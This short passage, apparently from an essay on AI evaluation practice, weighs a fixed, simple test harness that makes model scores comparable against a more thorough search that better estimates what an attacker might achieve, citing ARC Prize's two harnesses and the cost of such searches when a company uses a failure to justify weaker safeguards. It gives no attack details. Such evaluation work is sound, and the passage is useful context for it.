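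A developer can run both kinds of test, as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses. A fixed, simple setup makes models' scores comparable, and a more thorough search gives a better idea of what an attacker might achieve. Running both costs more, and the search needs most of the money when a company wants to use a failure to justify weaker safeguards.
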